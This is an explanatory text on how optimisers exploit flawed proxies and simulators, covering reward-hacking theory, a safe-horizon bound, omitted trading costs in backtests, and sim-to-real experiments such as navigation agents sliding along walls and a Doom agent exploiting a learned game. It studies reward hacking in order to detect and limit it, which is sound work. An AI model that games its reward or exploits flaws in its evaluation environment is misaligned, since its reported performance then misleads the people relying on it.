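The definition is modelled on one for *reward hacking*, in which the optimiser pursues a proxy, a flawed substitute for the true goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic (1) above cleaning the other two rooms (0), although their true values are 1 and 2. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the true order of two cleaning plans.

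A simulator with massless legs predicts the wrong next state, so it can be exploitable in the 2026 paper's sense. A backtest without costs calculates the wrong reward, so its failure is a case of reward hacking. Whenever a wrong prediction of states reverses the ranking of two policies, there is also a wrong reward that reverses it. The converse is false, because if the reward depends only on the action and each policy repeats one action forever, errors about the next state cannot change any policy's value.

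The paper's main theorem covers sets of policies that allow small adjustments in every direction, such as all policies that choose actions at random with adjustable probabilities. On such a set, every simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies in exactly the true order or gives them all the same score. (The theorem also leaves out the case in which all policies are truly equal.)

The proof compares the small policy adjustment that raises the simulated value fastest with the one that raises the true value fastest. If the two point in different directions at any policy, some adjustment raises the simulated value and lowers the true one, which produces a reversed pair. The directions can match throughout a region, however small, only if the two rankings agree everywhere. So if the rankings disagree anywhere, there are reversed pairs even among nearly optimal policies, and limiting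 the search to those policies doesn't avoid the problem.

The same theorem covers wrong rewards, so strategies A and B can illustrate it. Suppose trading costs 5 basis points per round trip and there is a third option, cash, which earns nothing. The backtest omits the trading cost but still ranks the three options correctly, with A first and cash last. Now suppose the analyst can divide the capital among them.

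| Portfolio | Return in the backtest | True return |
|---|---|---|
| All in A | 20% | 7.5% |
| Half in A, half in cash | 10% | 3.75% |
| All in B | 6% | 5.5% |

The backtest ranks the half-and-half portfolio above B, although B earns more in reality. This error does no harm because the optimiser puts everything in A, which is in fact the best choice.

The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but the optimiser may still end up with a good policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are conservative in this way. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly, as occurring only when the optimised policy does worse in reality than a base policy, such as typical human driving. If strategy B is the base policy, choosing A would be a failure at a cost of 10 basis points but not at 5.

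The theorem also does not apply to an analyst who picks from a fixed list of strategies. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for almost any finite list of policies, some imperfect proxy never reverses the true order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample to the equivalent claim about simulators, which shows that the guarantee can fail for them. The paper describes exploitation as persisting on finite lists, but every possible simulator in the counterexample ranks the three policies in the true order. There is therefore nothing to exploit, and the counterexample does not show that picking from a fixed list is dangerous.

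Harmful reversals are still common in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments with flawed proxies for nine tasks, in which optimisation led to reward hacking in five. In some cases the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed.

### The safe horizon

Because small reversals hardly matter, the 2026 paper also asks when large ones are impossible. Choose a tolerance ε, and count a reversal only if the two policies differ by more than ε both in the simulator and in reality. Such reversals cannot occur if the effective horizon h is no longer than the *safe horizon*

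H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

where rewards again lie between 0 and 1 and the simulated rewards are correct. This follows from Lobel and Parr's bound. If both differences exceed ε, the simulator's errors on the two policies add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error exceeds ε. A horizon short enough to keep every error at or below ε therefore rules out the reversal.

If ε is 1, which is the most a policy can earn in one step, the formula reduces to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A simulator that puts up to 1% of probability on the wrong next states then has a safe horizon of 11 steps. Making the horizon about ten times as long, 101 steps, requires an error a hundred times smaller, 0.01%.

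Even within the safe horizon, the chosen policy can fall short of the best one by more than ε. A reversal does not count if the two policies are nearly tied in the simulator, however far apart they are in reality. In that case, only the general bound of twice the largest error, or 2ε, limits the shortfall.

Several assumptions limit the formula's practical use:

- It assumes a finite number of states and actions, whereas positions, speeds and most financial quantities vary continuously or nearly so.
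- δ is the worst error in any state, including states for which nobody has data. Developers usually know only an average error on recorded data.
- δ ignores how far off a prediction is. If a simulator with no randomness places a robot's foot one millimetre from where it truly lands, all the probability is on the wrong state and δ is 1. The safe horizon is then only 1 + ε steps, even if the millimetre makes no difference.

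For continuous systems, Dann and colleagues suggest measures that take distance into account.

The formula can also be far too cautious. In one small example with a horizon of 10, it allowed reversals of up to 8.79, but the largest actual reversal was 0.66. In another, it allowed up to 8.52, and the largest was 4.35. A long horizon therefore makes this kind of guarantee unavailable, but it does not show that a simulator is unsafe.

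### When the world responds to the policy

So far, the real world has followed the same rules no matter which policy is in use. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that this assumption fails when governments change economic policy. Economists at the time fitted equations to past data and used them to simulate new policies. Their models had the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, eₜ)

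where y is the state of the economy, x is the government's policy, e is a random shock and θ is a set of numbers estimated from the data. The simulation is valid only if θ stays the same when the policy changes. But θ reflects the decisions of people and firms, which depend on what they expect the government to do. This argument is known as the Lucas critique.

Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, an apparent trade-off in which higher inflation brings lower unemployment and higher output. Suppose firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because they mistake part of the general rise for stronger demand for their own goods. Output is then above its trend by, say, half the difference between actual and expected inflation. If inflation has averaged 2% and firms expect that to continue, output in a year of 4% inflation is 1% above trend. An economist who fits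 an equation to these years and simulates permanent inflation of 4% will predict that output stays 1% above trend. But once firms come to expect 4%, output returns to trend.

The fitted equation could have forecast output well as long as average inflation stayed at 2%. Lucas therefore argued that accurate short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can compare policies. His objection applies even to a perfect model of the recorded period, so the resulting loss counts as change. The 2D bound still holds if J(π) means the value of a policy after everyone has adapted to it, but data from before the policy cannot show how large D is in that case.

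Lucas thought that economists could estimate how people respond to a stable policy rule that everyone understands. Such estimates are less useful to a trading firm because it normally keeps its rules secret.

In a backtest, the recorded traders cannot respond to the strategy's orders. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019) warn in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* that a strategy trained on replayed data may learn to exploit price patterns that would not exist if the market reacted. Replay also leaves out market impact. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) points out that this impact can be indirect, since a limit order, which waits for a stated price, can move the market when other traders see it and adjust their own orders.

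Researchers still train policies on replayed data, often to keep the work manageable. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) trains programs that offer both to buy and to sell. Among its limitations, it lists zero fees and recorded traders who do not respond to the programs' orders.

The missing market response matters more when the algorithm's orders are larger. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) describes a replay of one futures contract that fills the algorithm's orders without taking any trades away from others. The paper describes this assumption as mild when the algorithm accounts for 4.5% of trading volume and strained at 6.9%.

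The alternative is a simulator in which the market reacts. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) argues that this is essential because ignoring the user's own effect on the market overstates profits and understates risk. Balch and colleagues built such a market from hundreds of simple artificial traders, but note it is unclear how realistic these markets are. An optimiser can also exploit mistakes in how the artificial traders react.

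## Adding realistic trading costs to backtested strategies

A researcher can measure how much of a backtest's profit depends on free and instant trading by keeping the strategy and prices fixed and changing only how orders are executed. Any difference in profit then comes from execution, not from a lucky choice of strategy or a change in the market. The accuracy of the result depends on the cost model, which has to cover every way a real trade can differ from a simulated trade at the recorded price.

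### The cost of one order

A *market order* trades at once at the best prices on offer. For a buyer, its cost as a fraction of the price at the moment of decision is roughly

cost = fee + half the spread + delay + Yσ√(Q/V)

The buyer pays half the spread because the reference price is usually midway between the best buying and selling prices. The delay cost is the price movement between the decision and the order's arrival at the exchange. Market impact is estimated as Yσ√(Q/V), where Q is the number of shares in the order, V is the number the whole market trades in a day, and σ is the standard deviation of the share's daily returns. Y is a constant, often near 1, which traders estimate from their own past orders. The square root is based on the empirical finding that an order four times as large typically moves the price about twice as far.

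Suppose a strategy buys 10,000 shares at $50 in a stock with a daily volume of one million shares and a daily volatility of 2%. The order is 1% of daily volume, and the square root of 0.01 is 0.1. If Y is 1, the impact is 0.1 times 2%, or 20 basis points.

| Cost | Assumption | Basis points | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | 1 basis point | 1 | 50 |
| Half the spread | Spread of 4 basis points | 2 | 100 |
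| Delay | Price rises 3 basis points before arrival | 3 | 150 |
| Market impact | 1% of daily volume | 20 | 1,000 |
| Total | | 26 | 1,300 |

Doubling the order raises impact to 28 basis points and applies it to twice as many shares, so the total impact cost is 2.8 times as large. For an order of 100 shares, impact is only 2 basis points and the other costs matter more.

Many simulators make impact proportional to order size instead. TradeArena, an open-source program for testing LLM trading agents, multiplies the order's share of volume by a constant, then adds half the spread, a fixed slippage and a tenth of the gap between the period's highest and lowest prices. A proportional rule that gives the correct 20 basis points for the 10,000-share order would underestimate the cost of smaller orders and overestimate the cost of larger ones. It would charge a 100-share order 0.2 basis points instead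 of 2, and a 40,000-share order 80 instead of 40.

TradeArena describes its default settings as stress-test assumptions, not estimates of what a broker's customers would pay. Ordinary price and volume records do not contain the spread, the queue of waiting orders, the fee or the delay, so estimating these requires quotes and records of real orders.

Even the exchange's fee can be large. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replays trading on Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Under the paper's fee schedule, the fee for buying a 50-cent contract immediately is 1.75 cents, or 3.5% of the contract's price. The fee is about a quarter as much if the buyer waits for a seller.

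An order may also fill only in part. Suppose the price then rises 60 basis points above its level at the decision. In a frictionless backtest, the 10,000-share order earns $3,000, while the full order in the table earns $1,700. If only 6,400 shares fill, impact falls to 16 basis points and the total cost to 22, but the strategy earns just $1,216 because it misses the gain on the other 3,600 shares. If the price had fallen by 60 basis points instead, not buying those shares would have avoided a loss of the same size. Partial fills are not equally likely before rises and falls; if they were, they would do little harm on average.

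### Why losing orders fill more often

A trader can avoid paying the spread by posting a limit order and waiting. Suppose a buyer's limit order joins the queue at the best buying price, $50.00. If enough sellers arrive to use up the whole queue, the buyer gets the shares just as the price drops. If the price rises first, the order goes unfilled and the buyer misses the gain. Orders therefore tend to fill when the trader would rather they hadn't, which is called *adverse selection*.

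Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues (2025), in *To Make, or to Take, That Is the Question*, measured the effect with real money on Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. For a week in February 2024 they kept a minimum-sized buy order and sell order at the best prices for a Bitcoin futures contract, without any forecasting. They cancelled an order only when the price moved away from it. Of 232,897 orders, 55% filled.

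The chance of a fill ranged from about 30%, when an order joined a long queue opposite a short one, to over 90% in the reverse case. A short queue of buyers facing a long queue of sellers also tends to precede a price fall, so a buy order is most likely to fill when it is most likely to lose money. On average, the orders lost about 0.8 basis points within seconds, or 0.3 after the rebate that the exchange's best customers receive for posting limit orders.

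These small losses can ruin a strategy that looks safe on paper. A basic *market maker* posts a buy order and a sell order, then closes its position when the second one fills. If the price never moved between the two fills, the strategy would earn the spread plus two rebates, or about 1 basis point per round trip. When Albers and colleagues reconstructed its results from real orders they had placed, it lost an average of 0.43 basis points per trade, and almost 60% in a little over three days.

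A strategy that used market orders to buy when the queue of buyers was much longer than the queue of sellers, and to sell in the reverse case, made about 1 basis point per round trip before fees. Fees of 1.5 basis points on each side turned that into a loss of about 2 basis points. With limit orders, the same signal lost 0.47 basis points per trade because the orders usually missed the price moves that the signal predicted correctly.

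Delay also causes adverse selection for traders who want to trade immediately. In *The good, the bad, and latency*, Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues (2025) report sending more than three million tiny market orders to the exchange Bybit during a week in April 2023. They sent the orders in pairs, one buy and one sell, and recorded whether each got the price displayed when they sent it. An order limited to that price would have failed whenever the market order got a worse price.

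Overall, 1.35% of orders would have failed, but nearly all of those would have made money if they had gone through. The team fitted a simple rule to the results, which put the failure rate at 0.09% for orders followed by a loss or no price change. For orders that would have gained 2 basis points, the rate was about 9% on Bybit and about 31% in a smaller experiment with 40,000 orders on Binance.

The likely reason is that when a public signal shows the price is about to rise, other buyers try to get the same shares and sellers try to cancel their offers. If one seller is trying to cancel, *n* rivals are trying to buy, and the messages arrive in random order, our order fills only if it is the first of *n* + 2 to arrive. With three rivals, that happens one time in five. An order for a bad trade almost always fills because nobody competes for it.

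A backtest that cancels orders at random misses most of the loss caused by failed orders. Suppose a strategy places 100 orders, of which 55 would gain 2 basis points each and 45 would lose 2, for a total gain of 20 basis points before fees. At the Binance failure rates, about 17 of the winning orders fail and almost none of the losing ones do, so the strategy loses about 14.5 basis points. If the same number of orders failed at random, it would still gain about 16.5.

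Albers and colleagues propose making each simulated order's chance of failure depend on the return that follows it. This uses hindsight, but only to make the simulation less favourable to the strategy. The failure rates come from minimum-sized orders in cryptocurrency markets, so a stock trader would need to estimate new ones. Larger orders should do worse than these did.

### Changing only the execution rules

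Few developers of AI traders model trading costs. *CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026) cites an audit of 77 studies of LLM trading. The audit classed 19 of them as primary studies of agents trading in a continuous loop, and only one of those 19 stated an explicit cost model.

Xue's ranking experiment shows when this omission matters, as the top policy on volatile paths fell to sixth under more realistic execution. Five policies took their signals from LLMs and seven followed fixed rules, and the main experiment had 2,462 runs. The near-ideal execution rules filled every order immediately, with a commission of 1 basis point and slippage of 2 basis points. The default execution rules added a delay of one period, price impact proportional to order size, a charge that rose with the period's price range, and a cap on each order of 5% of trading volume. Other settings raised the spread to 20 basis points,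 lengthened the delay to three periods or lowered the cap to 1%. The harshest setting made all three changes and doubled the price impact.

The agreement between the near-ideal and default rankings was 0.21 on volatile paths (95% interval 0.00 to 0.52) and 0.82 on calm paths (95% interval 0.48 to 0.94). Each account held only $100,000, so impact stayed well below 1 basis point and no rule-based policy reached the cap. That leaves mainly the delay and the price-range charge to explain the change in ranking, along with randomness in the LLMs' answers.

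The low figure comes from an unusually fragile ranking. The policies could trade only two assets, and several scored so closely that small changes were enough to reorder them. When Xue ran the same 11 policies on volatile paths with more assets, agreement rose from 0.24 with two assets to 0.85 with ten, although the intervals again overlapped. On real prices for eight exchange-traded funds and Bitcoin, the seven rule-based policies kept much the same order, with agreement between 0.71 and 0.90.

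Harsher rules sometimes changed the ranking less. On volatile paths, agreement with the near-ideal ranking was 0.52 under the harshest rules, compared with 0.21 under the default ones. But when Xue tested only the rule-based policies and worsened impact, delay and the volume cap together, agreement fell from 1.0 in a liquid market to 0.81 in a typical one and 0.43 in an illiquid one.

*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026), which introduced TradeArena, reports a much larger effect. In one experiment, a rule-based agent made weekly decisions on the S&P 500 index, Bitcoin and Ethereum from May 2021 to May 2026.

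| Version | Five-year return | Largest fall from a peak | Rejected orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, ideal execution | 96.5% | 36.5% | 0 |
| Agent, realistic execution, position limits | 13.6% | 36.6% | 62 |
| Agent, realistic execution, no position limits | 7.5% | 51.0% | 221 |
| Buy and hold, realistic execution | 14.3% | 62.6% | 68 |

With ideal execution the agent's trading appears outstanding, but with realistic execution it earns slightly less than buying and holding. The gap of 83 percentage points is due to execution alone only if the two tests were otherwise identical. Xue describes the ideal case as the same agent under idealised execution but does not state whether the position limits applied. The falls from a peak were almost identical in the two cases, which suggests that the limits did apply, since the agent without them had a much larger fall.

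The experiment covers one stretch of history and three assets, two of which rose and fell sharply, so a few missed trades could account for much of the gap. On artificial prices, the same comparison gave returns of 48.6% and 42.3%, a gap of only about 6 percentage points. Those tests also suggest that delay hurts returns most. Lengthening it reduced the 42.3% return by almost 15 points, compared with 4 points for higher trading costs and less than 1 for lower liquidity. These averages come from only three sets of artificial prices.

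Delaying orders can also improve a strategy's returns by chance. In a test on 51 US stocks, covering 40 hourly decisions, the agent lost 1.4% under the standard execution rules and gained 2.0% with a longer delay. The late orders had left it holding different shares, which did better that week. A comparison of execution rules therefore needs many price histories, because changing when orders fill also changes which price moves affect the strategy's returns.

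### Stock anomalies after costs

Finance researchers have published hundreds of *anomalies*, company characteristics that seem to predict share returns. To test one, they typically simulate buying the shares that score best on it and short-selling those that score worst. The headline results usually exclude trading costs.

In *A Taxonomy of Anomalies and Their Trading Costs*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2016) found that most anomaly strategies that replaced less than half of their portfolio each month still earned significant returns after costs if they were designed to keep costs down, but few with higher turnover did. The most effective way to cut costs was to set a stricter standard for buying a share than for keeping it, which avoids repeated trades in a share whose score hovers around the cut-off.

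Chen and Velikov (2023), in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, studied 204 anomalies. They estimated that the average anomaly's expected return is 4 basis points a month after subtracting spreads and allowing for the decline in returns after publication and in the modern trading era. By contrast, Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz (2012), in *Trading Costs of Asset Pricing Anomalies*, concluded that the main anomalies remain profitable on a large scale. They used almost a trillion dollars of real trades by one large money manager and found costs less than a tenth as large as earlier studies had suggested.

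Much of this disagreement comes from whose costs each study measures. Estimates from public market data show roughly what a typical trader pays to trade immediately. A large manager can split an order into small pieces, wait for sellers to come to it and put off trades that look expensive. The manager's figures are better evidence than the public estimates only for a firm with similar systems and patience. Even such a firm cannot rely on them for a strategy whose signal expires within an hour, because it has no time to wait.

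Part of the fall from the published returns to 4 basis points comes from anomalies weakening over time, which cheaper trading would not reverse. But Chen and Velikov left out market impact, so a large fund trading immediately could do worse than their estimate.

### Subtracting costs or optimising with them

The simplest correction is to run a frictionless backtest, count the trades and subtract a cost for each. This works well enough when every order would have filled and costs are a small, steady fraction of each trade's value. It goes wrong when execution changes what the strategy does next. For example, a missed purchase leaves more cash and a different portfolio, so the next order differs.

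Xue found that a policy's own fill rate and slippage explained less than 2% of the variation in how far it moved in the ranking. A policy's rank also depends on how the same frictions affect the other policies, so Xue recommends rerunning the whole comparison with the frictions included.

Rerunning a backtest with trading costs doesn't change the strategy, which was optimised as if trading were free. Suppose the strategy makes three trades with expected gains of 2, 8 and 20 basis points, and each trade costs 10. The total after costs is zero, so the analyst may discard the strategy. An optimiser that included costs in its search would make only the third trade, for an expected net gain of 10 basis points.

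Trading less does not guarantee a better result. Xue added a version of one rule-based policy that traded only when an asset's share of the portfolio drifted by more than 5 percentage points. It made about a quarter fewer trades under the default rules, but on volatile paths it still fell from first place to sixth. However, Xue fixed the threshold in advance, and a search that included costs might have chosen a different one.

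Including costs also determines how much to buy. Return to the share that will rise by 60 basis points, and suppose that figure already allows for the cost of selling later. Fee, spread and delay take 6 basis points whatever the size of the order, so the expected profit on an order of Q shares is

profit = $50 × Q × (0.0054 − 0.02Y√(Q/V))

An optimiser that ignored trading costs would buy as many shares as its capital allowed. With Y equal to 1, profit peaks at $2,916 when the trade is 32,400 shares and impact costs 36 basis points. The trade loses money above 72,900 shares.

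This optimum depends heavily on Y. If the true value is 2, the order of 32,400 shares incurs 72 basis points of impact and loses $2,916, whereas the best order, 8,100 shares, would have made $729. An optimiser that includes costs can therefore exploit errors in the cost model, just as a frictionless one exploits the absence of costs. It favours trades whose costs the model underestimates, such as large orders in thinly traded shares or limit orders that the simulator fills too readily.

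A developer can limit this risk by fitting the failure rates, the delay and Y to real orders, then checking whether the chosen strategy stays profitable at double the costs. Tuning a strategy to reduce its costs also adds trials on the same history, so some of the improvement will be luck. Chen and Velikov found that cost-saving designs produced impressive returns after costs in the data used to develop them, but expected returns were negligible once they allowed for the later decline.

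## Experiments that compare the simulator with the true environment

Changing a simulator's rules shows how much the results depend on them, but not which rules are right. To check the rules, researchers run the same policy in the simulator and in the setting it imitates, then compare the scores. If the scores differ by more than chance variation between runs can explain, the simulator is wrong about something that matters to that policy. For robots, the comparison takes days of physical trials. It is much quicker for a policy that plays a video game, because the game itself is the true environment.

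### Robots that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested nine navigation models on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Each model had to steer the robot to a point at a given distance and direction and stop within 20 centimetres of it. The team set up three layouts of cardboard obstacles in a lab, scanned each in 3D, and loaded the scans into Habitat, a widely used navigation simulator. Each model made 45 trips in the lab and 45 in the simulator. The lab trips took about 40 hours in total.

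To summarise the results, the team used a *simulation-to-reality correlation coefficient*. If model i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all models, the coefficient is

Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² )

This is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if real scores rise linearly with simulated scores and close to 0 if simulated scores don't help predict real ones.

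With the settings of a 2019 Habitat contest, the correlation between success rates in simulation and on the robot was only 0.18. All but one of the models succeeded on nearly every simulated trip, but their success on the robot varied widely. The correlation was higher, at 0.60, for a score called SPL, which multiplies success by the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. Even so, 9 of the 36 pairs of models changed order between simulation and reality.

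Much of the problem came from how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas the real LoCoBot stops when its bumper touches something. Many simulators allow sliding because it makes control smoother for human players. The models had learned to drive into obstacles and slide around corners. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from its start to its end, so a slide around a corner counted as a shortcut through the wall, and some routes were scored as shorter than the shortest possible route.

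The team then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. Turning off both sliding and movement error gave the best match, raising the coefficient to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL. Five pairs of models still changed order between simulation and reality. Real robots do make movement errors, so the better match without them suggests that Habitat modelled them unrealistically.

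The correlation of 0.844 is probably too high, because the team chose the settings using the same nine models. With only nine models, both correlations are also imprecise. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.55 to 0.75 for the original 0.18, and 0.41 to 0.97 for 0.844. The sliding exploit is not in doubt, because its physical cause is clear.

Despite the poor correlation, the model with the best SPL on the robot, 0.74, also came first in the simulator with sliding, where it scored 0.81. But two other models scored 0.80 there and only 0.58 and 0.61 on the robot, so a slightly different test could easily have put one of them first in the simulator.

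### Switching sliding off in newer agents

Habitat still allows sliding by default. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025) studied agents that must find the place shown in a photograph. A recent small network trained from scratch had a reported success rate of 92%, close to the 94% of a larger pre-trained agent. However, the small network's published code allowed sliding, while the pre-trained agent's code did not. Monaci and colleagues trained both designs with sliding on and with it off. The table gives the share of successful trips.

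| Training | Test | Small network | Pre-trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sliding | With sliding | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| Without sliding | Without sliding | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| With sliding | Without sliding | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| With sliding, then more training without | Without sliding | 65.7% | 79.6% |

Every figure in the table comes from simulation, so the table shows how much one simulator setting matters but doesn't measure how well either agent would navigate a real building.

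The first two rows understate how much the pre-trained agent depends on sliding, because they compare agents trained separately under each setting. When Monaci and colleagues took agents trained with sliding and switched it off only for the test, the pre-trained agent's success fell by 31 percentage points and the small network's by 29. Both often ran out of time, and many of the small network's failures came from getting stuck far from the goal. Pre-training helped the agent learn without sliding, but did not stop it from relying on sliding when that was available.

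The small network did better in the realistic test when it had trained with the unrealistic sliding setting (54.6% against 31.7%). Monaci and colleagues suggest that without sliding, an untrained agent gets stuck so often that it rarely sees the goal and cannot learn to recognise it. Training with sliding did no apparent harm in Kadian's results either. The three models trained with it averaged an SPL of 0.61 on the real robot, compared with 0.55 for the six trained without it, although the models also differed in the amount of simulated movement error. An unrealistic simulator can therefore be useful for training, as massless legs were for the backflipping robot, but the test still needs realistic collisions.

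### An agent trained inside a learned game

Programmers can switch off sliding because they wrote the rule that allows it. They can't do the same for the errors in a learned simulator, which are spread through a neural network. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of a scene from the video game Doom, where the agent has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task.

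The researchers first recorded 10,000 games in which the agent moved at random. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. An optimiser then searched for a controller that survived as long as possible in this predicted game. Finally, the controller played 100 rounds of the real game.

The second network gives probabilities for several possible next frames, and the program picks one at random. A setting called *temperature*, τ, controls how random the choice is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the network gives a monster a 10% chance of firing, or odds of 1 to 9. At a temperature of 1, the chance stays at 10%. At 0.1, the odds become 1 to 9¹⁰, or about one in 3.5 billion, so the monster practically never fires. At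 1.15, the chance rises to about 13%.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The agent got a nearly perfect score in the simulator without learning to dodge, but in the real game it scored slightly below the 210 achieved by random moves.

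Agents could also exploit the learned game when monsters could fire. In early experiments, one agent found a way of moving that kept some fireballs from forming and made others vanish. The controller had access to the predicting network's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find. The tricks typically led to situations that differed from those in the recorded games and that the network predicted incorrectly.

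A trick like this works best if the network responds to the same moves in the same way each time. Randomness makes the response less reliable, so actually dodging becomes the better way to survive. Domain randomisation, which varies a simulator's settings during training, relies on a similar effect. The extra randomness also made the learned game harder than the real one. With the randomness set to 1.15, the agent scored 174 points more in the real game than in the learned one, a negative transfer loss. At 1.30, the learned game was so hard that the agent learned less.

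Scores varied greatly from round to round, but in the real game a temperature of 1.15 beat 1.00 by about three standard errors over the 100 rounds, which is unlikely to be luck. In the learned game, scores fell with every increase in temperature, so a developer who relied on them would have chosen 0.10, the worst setting in the real game.

### A collapse that only the real game revealed

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, repeated the idea with a far more complex game, in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers and try to destroy each other's base. Kieto trained the policy only in a learned copy of the game, in runs of 1,400 steps. Similar systems usually keep such runs to 15 or 20 steps so that errors have less time to build up. Kieto then tested the policy against the built-in opponent in the real game.

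During training, the policy's wins repeatedly rose to about 30 out of 60 games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. No measure taken inside the learned game tracked real wins closely. Simulated reward had a correlation of 0.23 with real wins, and no other internal measure had a correlation stronger than 0.37 in either direction. Kills and deaths in the real game did track wins, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82, because the policy was learning to stop fighting. The learned game gave heroes too much reward for gaining experience safely and penalised them for dying, so a policy that avoided fights scored well.

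The learned game simulator predicted about the right number of tower falls on the recordings used to build it. In games played by the final policy, it predicted 1.79 times as many as happened. Its forecasts of heroes' and towers' health 200 steps ahead were less accurate than assuming that health would stay the same. The policy had moved to states where the simulator was wrong, which is a known risk in the theory of simulator error.

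Kieto kept retraining the learned game on the policy's newest real games and kept the policy close to its best earlier version. The policy then won 70% of its real games from one side of the map. It won none from the other side, but the supplied opponent also won none from that side when it played against itself.

Even after retraining, the simulator produced only 42% as many hero deaths as the real game. The policy took too many risks, losing 3.3 heroes for each one it killed. The simulator's low death rate may explain this, but Kieto points out that the link is an inference, since nobody has corrected the death rate to see whether the policy becomes more careful. The policy also played in much the same style before the retraining.

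### More accurate simulators, worse walking

Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined a published learned simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The simulator predicts the robot's next state from its last 32 states and commands, 50 times per simulated second. Policies train in it on runs of 100 steps, or two seconds. Singh had no robot, so built a conventional physics simulator by hand as the reference environment. The original developers' walking policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in this reference simulator.

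Singh made 18 copies of the published simulator and trained each a little further on data from the physics model. All 18 then predicted the robot's motion in that model better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead. Singh trained two or three policies inside each copy and ran them in the physics model. For 13 of the 18 copies, most of the policies failed there.

A policy counted as a failure if it scored below 0.15 on a scale where standing still earns 0.07 and the developers' policy earns 0.94. Policies trained in the unmodified simulator scored about 0.6. Twenty extra training steps at the original learning rate were enough to make a copy fail.

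The copies were more accurate mainly over short periods. Only 2 of the 18 beat the original at 100 steps, the length of the runs used in training. Each prediction becomes the input to the next, so small errors that a one-step test can miss may grow. In a separate experiment, Singh removed the smallest 30% of the weights from other simulators of the same design. The reduced simulators kept 90% of their advantage over a forecast of no change at one step and 39% at 100 steps. At 368 steps, they were worse than that forecast.

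A developer who chose the three copies with the lowest one-step error would have picked three that failed. Testing over 100 steps did not clearly solve this problem. Across the original and its 18 copies, the rank correlation between 100-step accuracy and walking was 0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.65.

Singh also built new simulators from the developers' public recording of 200 seconds of walking. The robot never falls in the recording, so the data has a kind of survivorship bias. Policies trained in three of these simulators fell in all 80 of their episodes in the physics model. Inside the simulators, at most 0.2% of episodes ended in a fall, and the policies earned more reward than one trained in the published simulator.

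Adding more varied data did not produce a walking policy either. Singh trained another simulator on 6 million steps from the physics model, including random motion and the behaviour of poor policies. A policy trained in this simulator learned to end each episode almost immediately, because a penalty for uncertain predictions outweighed the reward for walking. Singh attributes part of this failure to mistakes in the simulator's design.

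The most promising check was to run the developers' policy inside each simulator and see how well it walked. The policy's scores in the original simulator and its 18 copies had a correlation of about 0.8 with the walking scores of the policies trained in them. However, this check requires a policy that already works, and it may only measure how much each copy differs from the original.

Singh, the audit's sole author, tested one robot with one gait on flat ground. No policy ran on hardware, and the reference was also a simulator. Even the policies from the unmodified simulator fell in about a third of episodes, and the main statistical comparisons, which Singh fixed in advance, were inconclusive. The results are good evidence that short-range accuracy is not enough, but they only weakly indicate which check should replace it.

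### Accurate scores and correct rankings

A developer may want a simulator to predict how well a policy will do, or only to identify the best of several policies. A simulator can be good at one and bad at the other.

| Policy | Real success | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 45% | 64% |
| B | 62% | 47% | 62% |
| C | 64% | 49% | 60% |

Simulator X underestimates every policy by 15 percentage points, but its results have a correlation of 1 with the real results, and it correctly ranks C first. Simulator Y is never off by more than 4 points, but its correlation is −1, and it wrongly ranks A first.

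The correlation does not show that choosing A instead of C loses only 4 points. *SimFoundry* (2026) therefore also reports the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, this metric takes the largest difference in real performance between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences across policies. It is 0 for simulator X and 3.3 points for simulator Y.

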